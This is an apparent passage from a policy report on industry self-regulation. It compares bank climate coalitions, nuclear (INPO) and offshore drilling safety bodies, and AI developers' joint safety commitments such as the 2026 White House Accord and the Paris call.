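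There may have been no stricter text that two-thirds would accept. But a vote this lopsided, after what the association called a challenging process, suggests that the drafters kept negotiating until almost everyone was content. If so, they worked under something close to unanimity even though the formal rule required only a supermajority, as Hovi and Sprinz found for many environmental treaties. Alternatively, the drafters may have feared exit more than no votes, since a bank could leave by giving written notice. The association keeps members' votes and meeting minutes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

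In March 2024 Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, four of the largest American banks, left the Equator Principles. Citigroup had been one of the founders. Some of the four said they would still use the principles as a guide. Republican politicians had been attacking banks for years over environmental commitments that they saw as a boycott of the oil and coal industries. The annual fee, £7,500 in 2026 according to the Equator Principles Association's *Our Strategy*, is very unlikely to have been the reason the banks left.

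The remaining members did not loosen the standard to win the four back. One reason may be that banks usually share large project loans. If a borrower needs money from six banks and three of them follow the principles, the project has to comply even if the other three would accept less. A bank that has left the Equator Principles will therefore often lend under them anyway, much as certificate issuers must meet the rules of the strictest major browser. The principles also leave each bank free to decide what it finances. A coal plant can pass if its owner has done the assessments and consultations.

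### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: strict about results

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations support, tried to change what banks financed. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions. They had 18 months to set their first targets for 2030, and another 18 to cover all or most of nine polluting sectors, such as oil, steel and cement. The targets had to follow scientific scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C, with little or no temporary overshoot. Most members' countries had no similar legal requirement.

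The requirements still left gaps. A bank unable to meet a requirement could explain why, and members did not have to stop financing fossil fuels, as campaigners quoted in Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5°C climate target* had complained from the start.

The members held three votes that show how quickly the standard rose and fell:

| Vote | What members decided | Result |
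|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | To include capital markets business in the targets | Passed "comfortably" |
| April 2025 | To drop the 1.5°C requirement and make the guidelines optional | Passed "overwhelmingly" |
| August to October 2025 | To end the alliance as a membership body | Passed, no count published |

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's updated guidelines could be adopted only if more than half the members voted and two-thirds of the votes cast were in favour, according to its *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024). With 140 members, at least 71 had to vote, and if only 71 did, 48 yes votes were enough. The update closed a large gap in targets that covered only lending. When a bank helps an oil company sell $1 billion of bonds to investors, it lends nothing itself, so its lending targets leave out the emissions that the bonds finance. At some banks, this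 business accounts for more emissions than any other.

Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the rest of the six largest American banks had followed by early January. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that five leading Canadian banks left within weeks. On 15 April the alliance announced that its members had voted to accept "a wider range of net-zero pathways", as quoted in Portfolio Adviser's *NZBA members vote to drop 1.5°C alignment target requirement*. Members no longer had to set targets. Leasing Life reports that the alliance also dropped the previous year's capital markets rule, which was due to apply from November 2025. *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*, by economists at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, notes that the alliance still committed itself to the Paris Agreement. But that agreement aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and only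 to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, so the new text allowed for a good deal more warming than the old one.

Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends mainly to social and environmental projects, resigned in protest on the same day, according to BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. The alliance had now lost both more and less ambitious members. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August.

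On 27 August the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) paused its work and asked its members whether it should stop being a membership body and become a source of guidance. They agreed, and on 3 October the alliance announced that it would "cease operations immediately", as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. The guidance remains public for any bank to use.

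### Laggards inside or pressure from outside

Reluctant members may have weakened the standard. Large American banks had used the threat of exit before. In September 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that several of them might leave the wider finance coalition to which the alliance belonged, because a UN climate campaign linked to it had tightened its criteria on fossil fuels. The coalition loosened its tie to the campaign the following month. The vote of April 2025 also ended a year-long review, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, so the review must have begun months before Goldman Sachs left. Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, reports that the alliance's chair gave a reason unrelated to American politics, which was that he wanted the rules to reflect the slow pace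 of change in the real economy.

The American and Canadian banks had left before the April 2025 vote. In the simplest membership model, the departure of the least willing firms makes the next revision stricter. Here the next revision was looser, and a large majority of the remaining members supported it. A laggard veto would have kept the old text in place. If the thresholds were the same as in 2024, a two-thirds majority was needed both to tighten the standard that year and to loosen it a year later, so the voting rule explains neither result. The members had changed their view of their own interests.

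The other reading is that politics made membership riskier. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* connects the departures with pressure on climate coalitions, particularly in the United States. In 2022, nineteen state attorneys general began investigating the six big American banks because they belonged to the alliance. Texas, which restricts public business with financial firms that boycott energy companies, was reviewing whether several members qualified to underwrite its bonds. Competition law was another risk, since banks that jointly agree to lend less to an industry can look like a cartel. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made these threats more serious, and Goldman Sachs left a month later.

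The two readings differ on whether a looser standard would keep a bank in the alliance. Suppose membership brings a bank $20 million a year, through customers and staff who value it, but costs $25 million in lending that the bank has to refuse. The bank will leave, but it will stay if a looser standard cuts the cost to $15 million. Now suppose the standard costs the bank only $12 million, but membership also puts $30 million of state business at risk. The bank would leave even if the standard cost nothing, because it would still be $10 million worse off as a member.

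HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left after the alliance had dropped its most demanding rules, which fits the second case better. These banks are not American, but they do a lot of business in the United States. Barclays gave another reason: with most of the world's large banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Leaving also did less harm to a bank's reputation by then, because dozens of others had already left.

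Outside pressure therefore explains the timing of the departures better than a revolt of laggards does. It explains the loosening of the rules less well, because the alliance had started to consider that before the pressure peaked, and most of the remaining members seem to have wanted it. Some may have wanted it for legal reasons, since optional guidance is much harder to attack as a cartel than a binding rule. Without a record of how each member voted, outsiders cannot tell how many were protecting their lending and how many were following legal advice.

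### Industry expertise and its price

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former US Treasury official Graham Steele draws on the history of financial regulation to warn that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part in regulation but must never be all of it. He worries that a new regulatory system may entrench a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

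An episode from the 2008 crisis supports his view, although it involved a public agency's programme rather than an industry body. In 2004 the SEC began to supervise the largest American investment banks as whole groups, but only if they volunteered. The chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008, days after Lehman Brothers, one of the volunteers, had collapsed. He said that voluntary regulation did not work, and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's supervision.

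The case for industry expertise is that outsiders may not know what to look for. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) argues that review by people without the right knowledge can be worse than no review, and that the best experts usually work in the industry. Its author sits on an advisory board of the nuclear industry's self-regulator. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has likewise called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*.

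The dealers who sat on the NASD's committees understood the rules on quoting prices as well as anyone, and they used that knowledge to go after traders who cost them money. Christie and Schultz, who had never run a trading desk, found the problem in price data. The industry's expertise was more useful after 1996, when the industry could still help write the rules but no longer decided whether to bring a case.

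The two sides also agree more than they seem to. According to the opinion article, financial firms regulate themselves less out of altruism than from fear of disaster and of a government that might impose something worse. Steele would probably agree, since he objects to self-regulation that takes the government's place. They differ on how much the industry can be trusted once the fear fades, and that argument continues at FINRA. Corso (2026) reports in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that in September 2026 state regulators urged FINRA to watch more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public, just as it was considering giving them more leeway. The brokers will not vote on that rule either, but they will comment on it, and they have far more staff to write comments than their customers do.

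## Case histories from nuclear power and offshore drilling

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law requires membership, whereas brokers must belong to FINRA. The industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That accident had damaged every company in the industry, and the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes how this shared risk led the industry to regulate itself with surprising success.

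Offshore drilling companies had a similar experience in April 2010, when a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. BP operated the well, but the government suspended deepwater drilling for everyone. The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote safety standards for these companies and was also their main lobbyist.

### Who writes the nuclear criteria

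INPO inspects plants against its performance objectives and criteria. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO develops these jointly with the industry, and they often go beyond the rules of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But INPO writes them "without regard to constraints or agreements, such as labor agreements, of any individual member". If a utility's union contract conflicts with a criterion, the utility has to resolve the conflict itself. INPO's chief executive issues the final text, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

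A weak operator can therefore argue against a criterion but cannot block it alone. The utilities as a group have much more power because they elect INPO's board every year. In 2007 the board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of utilities. Taylor and Wolak report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (2012) that INPO's founders had wanted outside directors but dropped the idea because the industry might not have accepted such a board as legitimate.

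INPO's objectives are broad descriptions of good performance, which are probably easier to agree on than numerical limits. Agreeing that maintenance should be excellent commits an operator to little until an inspector finds its maintenance deficient. Much of INPO's stringency therefore comes from how it checks compliance.

### Grades, embarrassment and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon, describes how these checks worked. INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. After two weeks at a site and several more weeks of preparation and review, INPO graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

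Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, which INPO had not given since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the numbers "hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

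Poor grades also mean higher insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), whose staff can read the grades at INPO's office. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its coverage. Because federal rules require reactor owners to carry such insurance, leaving INPO could make a plant very hard to operate. The threat of exit, which gives laggards power in many voluntary bodies, is therefore weak at INPO.

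Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, which is most likely for catastrophes that market pressure does too little to prevent. NEIL fits these conditions fairly well, and sharing each other's losses gives its members a further reason to want strict inspections.

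INPO has since made its checks less uniform. According to the NRC's 2026 report, full reviews now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four. Plants that perform poorly get larger teams and closer monitoring between visits.

### The regulator in the background

INPO cannot legally close a plant, but the NRC can. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent stern letters, inspected again and met the company's executives, with little success. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to reopen the plant, and several top managers lost their jobs.

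Years of private pressure from INPO had not ended the stalemate. Taylor and Wolak credit the panel with ending it, but the panel had so much influence partly because the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

### What improved, and why

INPO's figures show large improvements at American nuclear plants:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical plant's output, as a share of the maximum | 63% | Over 91% |
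| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |

Workers' collective exposure to radiation also fell to about a seventh of its 1980s level. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This is consistent with INPO having forced laggards to improve, but some of those plants may have had bad luck before 1979, in which case their records would have improved anyway.

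INPO's effect is difficult to separate from the NRC's because the NRC changed its oversight after the same accident, and every utility joined INPO, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Taylor and Wolak list other possible causes, including joint research, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded higher output. Average output had also been rising since the early 1970s, before INPO existed.

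High output does not guarantee safety, either. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run. After those costs, it earns about $40,000 an hour when electricity sells for $55 per megawatt-hour, but almost $3 million an hour at $3,000, a price Texas reached in the summer of 2011. An owner who postpones a safety repair to keep selling at that price increases output but makes the plant more dangerous.

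Emergency shutdowns are better evidence because they usually mean something has gone wrong, but they do not reveal every danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught it in time.

### Secret grades

INPO originally sent its evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language so tactful that he concluded the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports. INPO then began giving each full report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said this change led to more open discussions.

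The public sees neither the reports nor the grades, so people who live near a plant graded 4 cannot find out. INPO does tell the regulator, the NRC, about serious problems at particular plants. When the campaign group Public Citizen requested documents about how INPO reported information to the agency, the NRC (1984) withheld some of them.

According to the Oil Spill Commission, the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outside researchers could test this by checking whether plants with good grades later had fewer serious problems, but INPO keeps the grades secret. Secrecy may well make inspectors more honest with the utilities, but it also prevents the public from checking the results.

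### A "lowest common denominator" offshore

API writes technical standards that oil companies use around the world. ANSI accredits it under consensus rules that give no single company a veto. The Oil Spill Commission nevertheless reported an industry representative's complaint that API's safety standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all operators could easily reach.

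The evidence for a laggard veto here is thin, although the description fits one. The phrase comes from one unnamed representative, and the Commission did not compare API's standards with stricter drafts that API committees had rejected. The standards could have been weak because a few companies held out against stricter ones, because most companies wanted them weak, or because API's staff did not want to suggest rules that regulators might adopt.

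The Commission mainly blamed API's double role. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had often copied API's standards into its own rules. An engineer who proposed a stricter standard might therefore also be proposing a stricter law for his own employer. In models of self-regulation, the threat of law pushes a reluctant industry to do more, but that threat was weak in offshore drilling because the industry wrote much of the law.

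One dispute shows that API could protect laggards without weakening a standard's text. In 1993 it published a recommended practice for managing safety and environmental risks. For years afterwards, it lobbied against the government's attempts to make such management systems compulsory, although many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea. This lobbying kept the practice voluntary, and companies could ignore it until the government made it mandatory in October 2010. The Commission considered the practice a reasonable starting point for reform.

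The Commission also noted that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Since many companies operate in both, it concluded that regulation and safety culture mattered more than the inherent dangers of drilling. But death rates are a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. BP reported in its sustainability review for 2009 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but its well exploded in April 2010.

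API rejected the criticism. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes API director Erik Milito, who accused the Commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". API added that the industry had already taken significant action to improve safety. Milito was right that one disaster cannot show how every company behaves. But the complaint about API's standards came from inside the industry, and the Commission also listed 79 Gulf accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well.

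### The Center for Offshore Safety

The Commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO. The institute's own staff and experts on loan would audit companies, which might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The Commission said the institute had to be separate from API, which it called "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because API worked by consensus. It also cited API's record of opposing safety regulation.

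API approved a Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, after studying other industries' programmes, including Responsible Care. ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety* reports that the programme would rely on independent auditors. So the Center adopted the idea of outside checks but remained part of API. A year later the head of the oil services company Baker Hughes said the Center had "lost its teeth", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *COS names Williams as executive director*.

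In 2016, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* still called for an independent safety organisation, and suggested that the Center could become one by separating from API. But in 2020 API announced the Center's new director alongside its own new vice president for policy, according to OE Digital's *API Names Upstream Policy VP*.

Not everyone wanted a complete separation. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy, in *API to establish offshore safety center* (2011), welcomed the Center's connection to the people who wrote API's standards. Auditors who see how a standard fails on a rig can help improve it, and INPO also both writes criteria and inspects plants. But INPO does not lobby, and the utilities have a separate organisation for that. Ellis told the Commission that INPO "cannot act as an advocate" for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear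 News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

### Too many differences for two cases

The two industries differ in almost every respect that could explain the results:

| | Nuclear power | Offshore drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 utilities with fixed sites and few designs | Large and small oil companies and their contractors, with rigs that move |
| Trade secrets | Fairly uniform technology | Varied technology that companies may not want rivals to see |
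| Liability | All reactor owners contribute after a severe accident | The responsible companies pay, with a cap on damages |
| Insurer | A mutual that uses INPO's grades | No industry-wide insurer tied to the Center |
| Regulator | Detailed oversight and power to close plants | Relied heavily on API's standards |
| Safety body | Does not lobby | Part of the lobbying organisation |

Shared liability gives companies a direct reason to watch each other. Suppose a fire caused by one of ten heater companies does $100 million of damage, and the company can pay only $10 million. If the other nine have to split the rest equally, each owes $10 million, which they might have avoided by inspecting the first company's factory. If the law instead caps the company's liability at $10 million, the victims bear the other $90 million and its competitors pay nothing.

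Devanney argues in a blog post, *Why is INPO far more effective than*, that American nuclear law made the plants "the effective insurers of each other". For offshore drilling, the law in 2010 capped a company's liability for damages at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. Smaller companies resisted a higher cap because they feared they could not afford the insurance.

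The number of companies is a less convincing explanation than it seems. Rees found that the nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". The accident and INPO were at least partly responsible for its later unity. The oil companies might have become more united too, though they worried that cooperation could expose them to antitrust claims.

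Comparing the two cases does not show how much liability, insurance, regulation and independence from lobbying each mattered, because the nuclear industry had the advantage in all four. It does not show the effect of consensus either. INPO consults its members and then issues its criteria, while API's committees have to reach agreement. But nobody knows whether API would have written stricter standards under INPO's procedure if the government had still copied them into law.

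New reactor companies may provide a better test. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of these companies are years from generating electricity, and INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading developers. But they have new designs and little experience of working together, so they resemble the oil companies more than the old utilities. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the new companies join because insurers require it, that would suggest insurance can sustain a strict standard even with a less active regulator. If they stay out, an accident at one of them could still turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

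## What AI developers have promised jointly, compared with their own policies

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent of INPO to inspect them. Since 2023, many of them have signed joint safety promises, mostly at the invitation of governments. Many also publish their own safety policies, so outsiders can compare the joint promises with what each company had already promised alone.

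This comparison is a rough test of the laggard veto. If the least willing signatory decides what goes into a joint text, the text should require no more than that company's existing policy. Suppose three heater companies have already set themselves limits of 80, 90 and 120 °C. A joint limit of 120 °C would fit the prediction, because the third company's policy already meets it, but a joint limit of 100 °C would not.

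The test can mislead, because a laggard with a veto may still accept something stricter than its own policy if it likes the fallback less. Where nobody checks compliance, a laggard doesn't need a veto, because it can sign a demanding text and ignore it, as polluters could in the early years of Responsible Care.

### Five joint texts

| Text | Date | Companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven, later 16 | Test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect models from theft, report publicly on capabilities and limits |
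| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | More than 20, but not Meta; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, document models, respect copyright |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of controls and audits |
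| Paris call | 9 November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Disclose risks, allow independent evaluation, be able to shut models down, report serious incidents |

The first text became stricter in one respect as more companies joined. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released. A company one generation behind could therefore launch its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the commitments would also cover a trailing company's new model if it was that company's best yet.

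The Seoul commitments are the clearest exception to the laggard prediction. They called for every signatory to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would identify and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, so the commitments went beyond most signatories' existing policies. Twelve companies have published frameworks since, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But each company chose its own thresholds, and a reluctant one could comply by publishing a framework that required very little.

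Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that do not sign have to show it some other way. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, while xAI objected to the copyright chapter. Neither company could block the code, because it did not need their signatures. The experts may still have softened it to get more companies to sign. Researchers could check this by comparing the three published drafts with the final text, as van der Ven did for sustainability standards.

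### The four layers of the White House Accord

Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the Accord, a one-page document, at the White House on 29 September 2026. On 3 December officials met the six companies again and set dates for putting it into practice, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. All six had published a safety framework by 2025, so it is possible to compare parts of the Accord with what they had already written or promised:

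| Layer in the Accord | What signatories had already written or promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them hacking other systems | All six had a framework, but none scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
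| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | At least one framework gave internal audit no role | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators who work inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024 | First review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

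The entry on internal audit follows from Stelling and colleagues' scores. Seven of the twelve frameworks they studied scored zero for involving internal audit. The six Accord signatories' frameworks are all among the twelve, and only five frameworks scored above zero, so at least one signatory must have scored zero. On this layer, the Accord therefore required more than the weakest signatory had written down a year earlier, though that company may have revised its framework since, or may have had an internal audit team that it did not mention.

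Some critics think the companies gave up nothing. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. The December dates are some evidence against this, because companies that already had an internal team and an external auditor would not need a deadline for getting them. But the White House may have relabeled existing arrangements and added dates.

The Accord's wording is weak. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly to establish standards. The closing lines are firmer, with the signatories stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

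A bigger weakness is that the Accord doesn't say how strict a company's controls must be. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose one developer tests every new model for two weeks to see whether it tries to break into other computers, and another tests for two hours. If both carry out their tests as planned, both can pass the audit. Responsible Care's later audits had the same weakness.

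The National Law Review points out that the Accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The Accord also does not specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors, so even directors with no other tie to the company depend on him for their seats. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the committee will review compliance only a month later, probably before the auditor has learned much.

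The Accord covers less than the 2023 commitments but has more built-in checks. The 2023 commitments included protection against model theft, labels for AI-generated content and public reporting on capabilities and limits, none of which the Accord mentions. But they didn't require anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises, while the Accord requires an outside review and a report to a committee of directors.

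### What the companies had asked for in public

AI Central also claims that the Accord commits its signatories to less than any of them had publicly demanded. This is true of Anthropic. In mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He also wanted the government to regulate all American frontier developers, with compulsory transparency, third-party audits and permanent evaluators inside each company. The Accord includes a voluntary version of the audits and doesn't address the pace of development.

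This is mostly true of OpenAI as well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, while an auditor may see only the tests a company chose to run and the records it kept.

The evidence is much thinner for the others. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a detailed demand. AI Central's examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other developers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The claim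 therefore holds for two signatories, perhaps three, and these were the companies that wanted the most.

Two leaders publicly asked for strict rules, then two weeks later signed a much weaker joint commitment alongside companies that had asked for less. This is the pattern a laggard veto would produce. Amodei told reporters the commitment was only "a start".

### Why the Accord does not prove a veto

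The companies did not vote on the Accord, and the government that shaped the text also signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the Accord "deliberately light-touch" and sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". If the White House wanted a light text, it would have produced one even if all six companies would have accepted much more. In the voting models, a laggard that makes the only proposal has the same advantage.

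The fallback gave the leaders little bargaining power. If Anthropic had refused, the other five would probably have ended up with the same text or none, and neither would have slowed development. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time", but it gives no date and sets no stricter rules to take effect if the companies do too little. That puts much less pressure on them than the deadline furniture makers faced in 2023.

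Outsiders would need the earlier drafts and the companies' comments on them to tell whether a particular company weakened the Accord, and nobody has published either. The attendance list doesn't help much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. They may have refused, or the White House may have wanted only six signatories.

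AI Central instead argues that the text is weak because this suits the leaders too. If Congress later makes the four layers compulsory, the six companies will have written the rules and will already comply, while smaller developers will have to pay for auditors and board committees. These costs are mostly fixed, so they burden small companies most. But this explanation fits badly with Amodei's request for permanent evaluators and government regulation, which would have cost small rivals a good deal more than the Accord does. A company that wanted to shut those rivals out had little reason to accept a weaker agreement.

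### A stricter text with fewer of the largest developers

Six weeks later, ten companies and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The other four signatories of the White House Accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are not on the list.

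The Paris call requires more disclosure than the Accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to interrupt the models' operation. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats in one public collection, and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control. The call is vaguer than the Accord on internal governance, since it only commits developers to strengthening their oversight.

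Only Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked for more than the Accord gave them, signed both texts. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, since the stricter text binds fewer of the largest developers. The others' absence from it also fits the prediction that laggards will stay out of a text they cannot weaken.

But the companies that stayed away may have had reasons unrelated to the call's content. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House may have preferred not to either. Britain and Japan also took part but were not among the first signatories. The call remains open, so Google or Meta could still join. The total of ten companies is also less impressive than it seems, because some, such as the video company Synthesia, do not train frontier models.

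BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the Paris call. If nobody does, a company gives up little by signing, and its signature may be better evidence of its relations with governments than of how careful it is.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Two studies have scored the companies, one on whether they kept a joint promise and the other on the policies they wrote after one:

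| Study | What it scored | Companies | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence, up to the end of 2024, of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks published after Seoul | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text. One was "internal red-teaming", in which a company's own staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company scored one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all the indicators for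 this commitment.

A company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some commitments also fit some signatories poorly, because a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend separate commitments for companies with different roles, and a public report six months after signing on what each company has done.

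The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored highest, with at least 60 per cent each. All six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI) had signed in the first round. The study cannot show that signing changed their behaviour, because large companies that already did this kind of work may have been the first to sign.

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored written policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They credited a promise if it was in the document, whether or not the company kept it or carried it out well. The scores also depend on the group's own view of what a good framework contains, and companies that have managed AI risks for only a few years would probably score low on criteria from older industries.

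A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one developer already promises each of these practices, so it is hard for the others to call them impossible. A joint text that required them all would be far stricter than anything the companies have signed. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance, at 75 against 20 per cent. Most of the Accord concerns governance, so it could raise the weaker companies' standards considerably even if it requires little of the strongest.

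The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Its summer 2025 edition graded companies on 33 indicators and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The order roughly matches what the companies have said and signed since. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more than the Accord, and Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris call.

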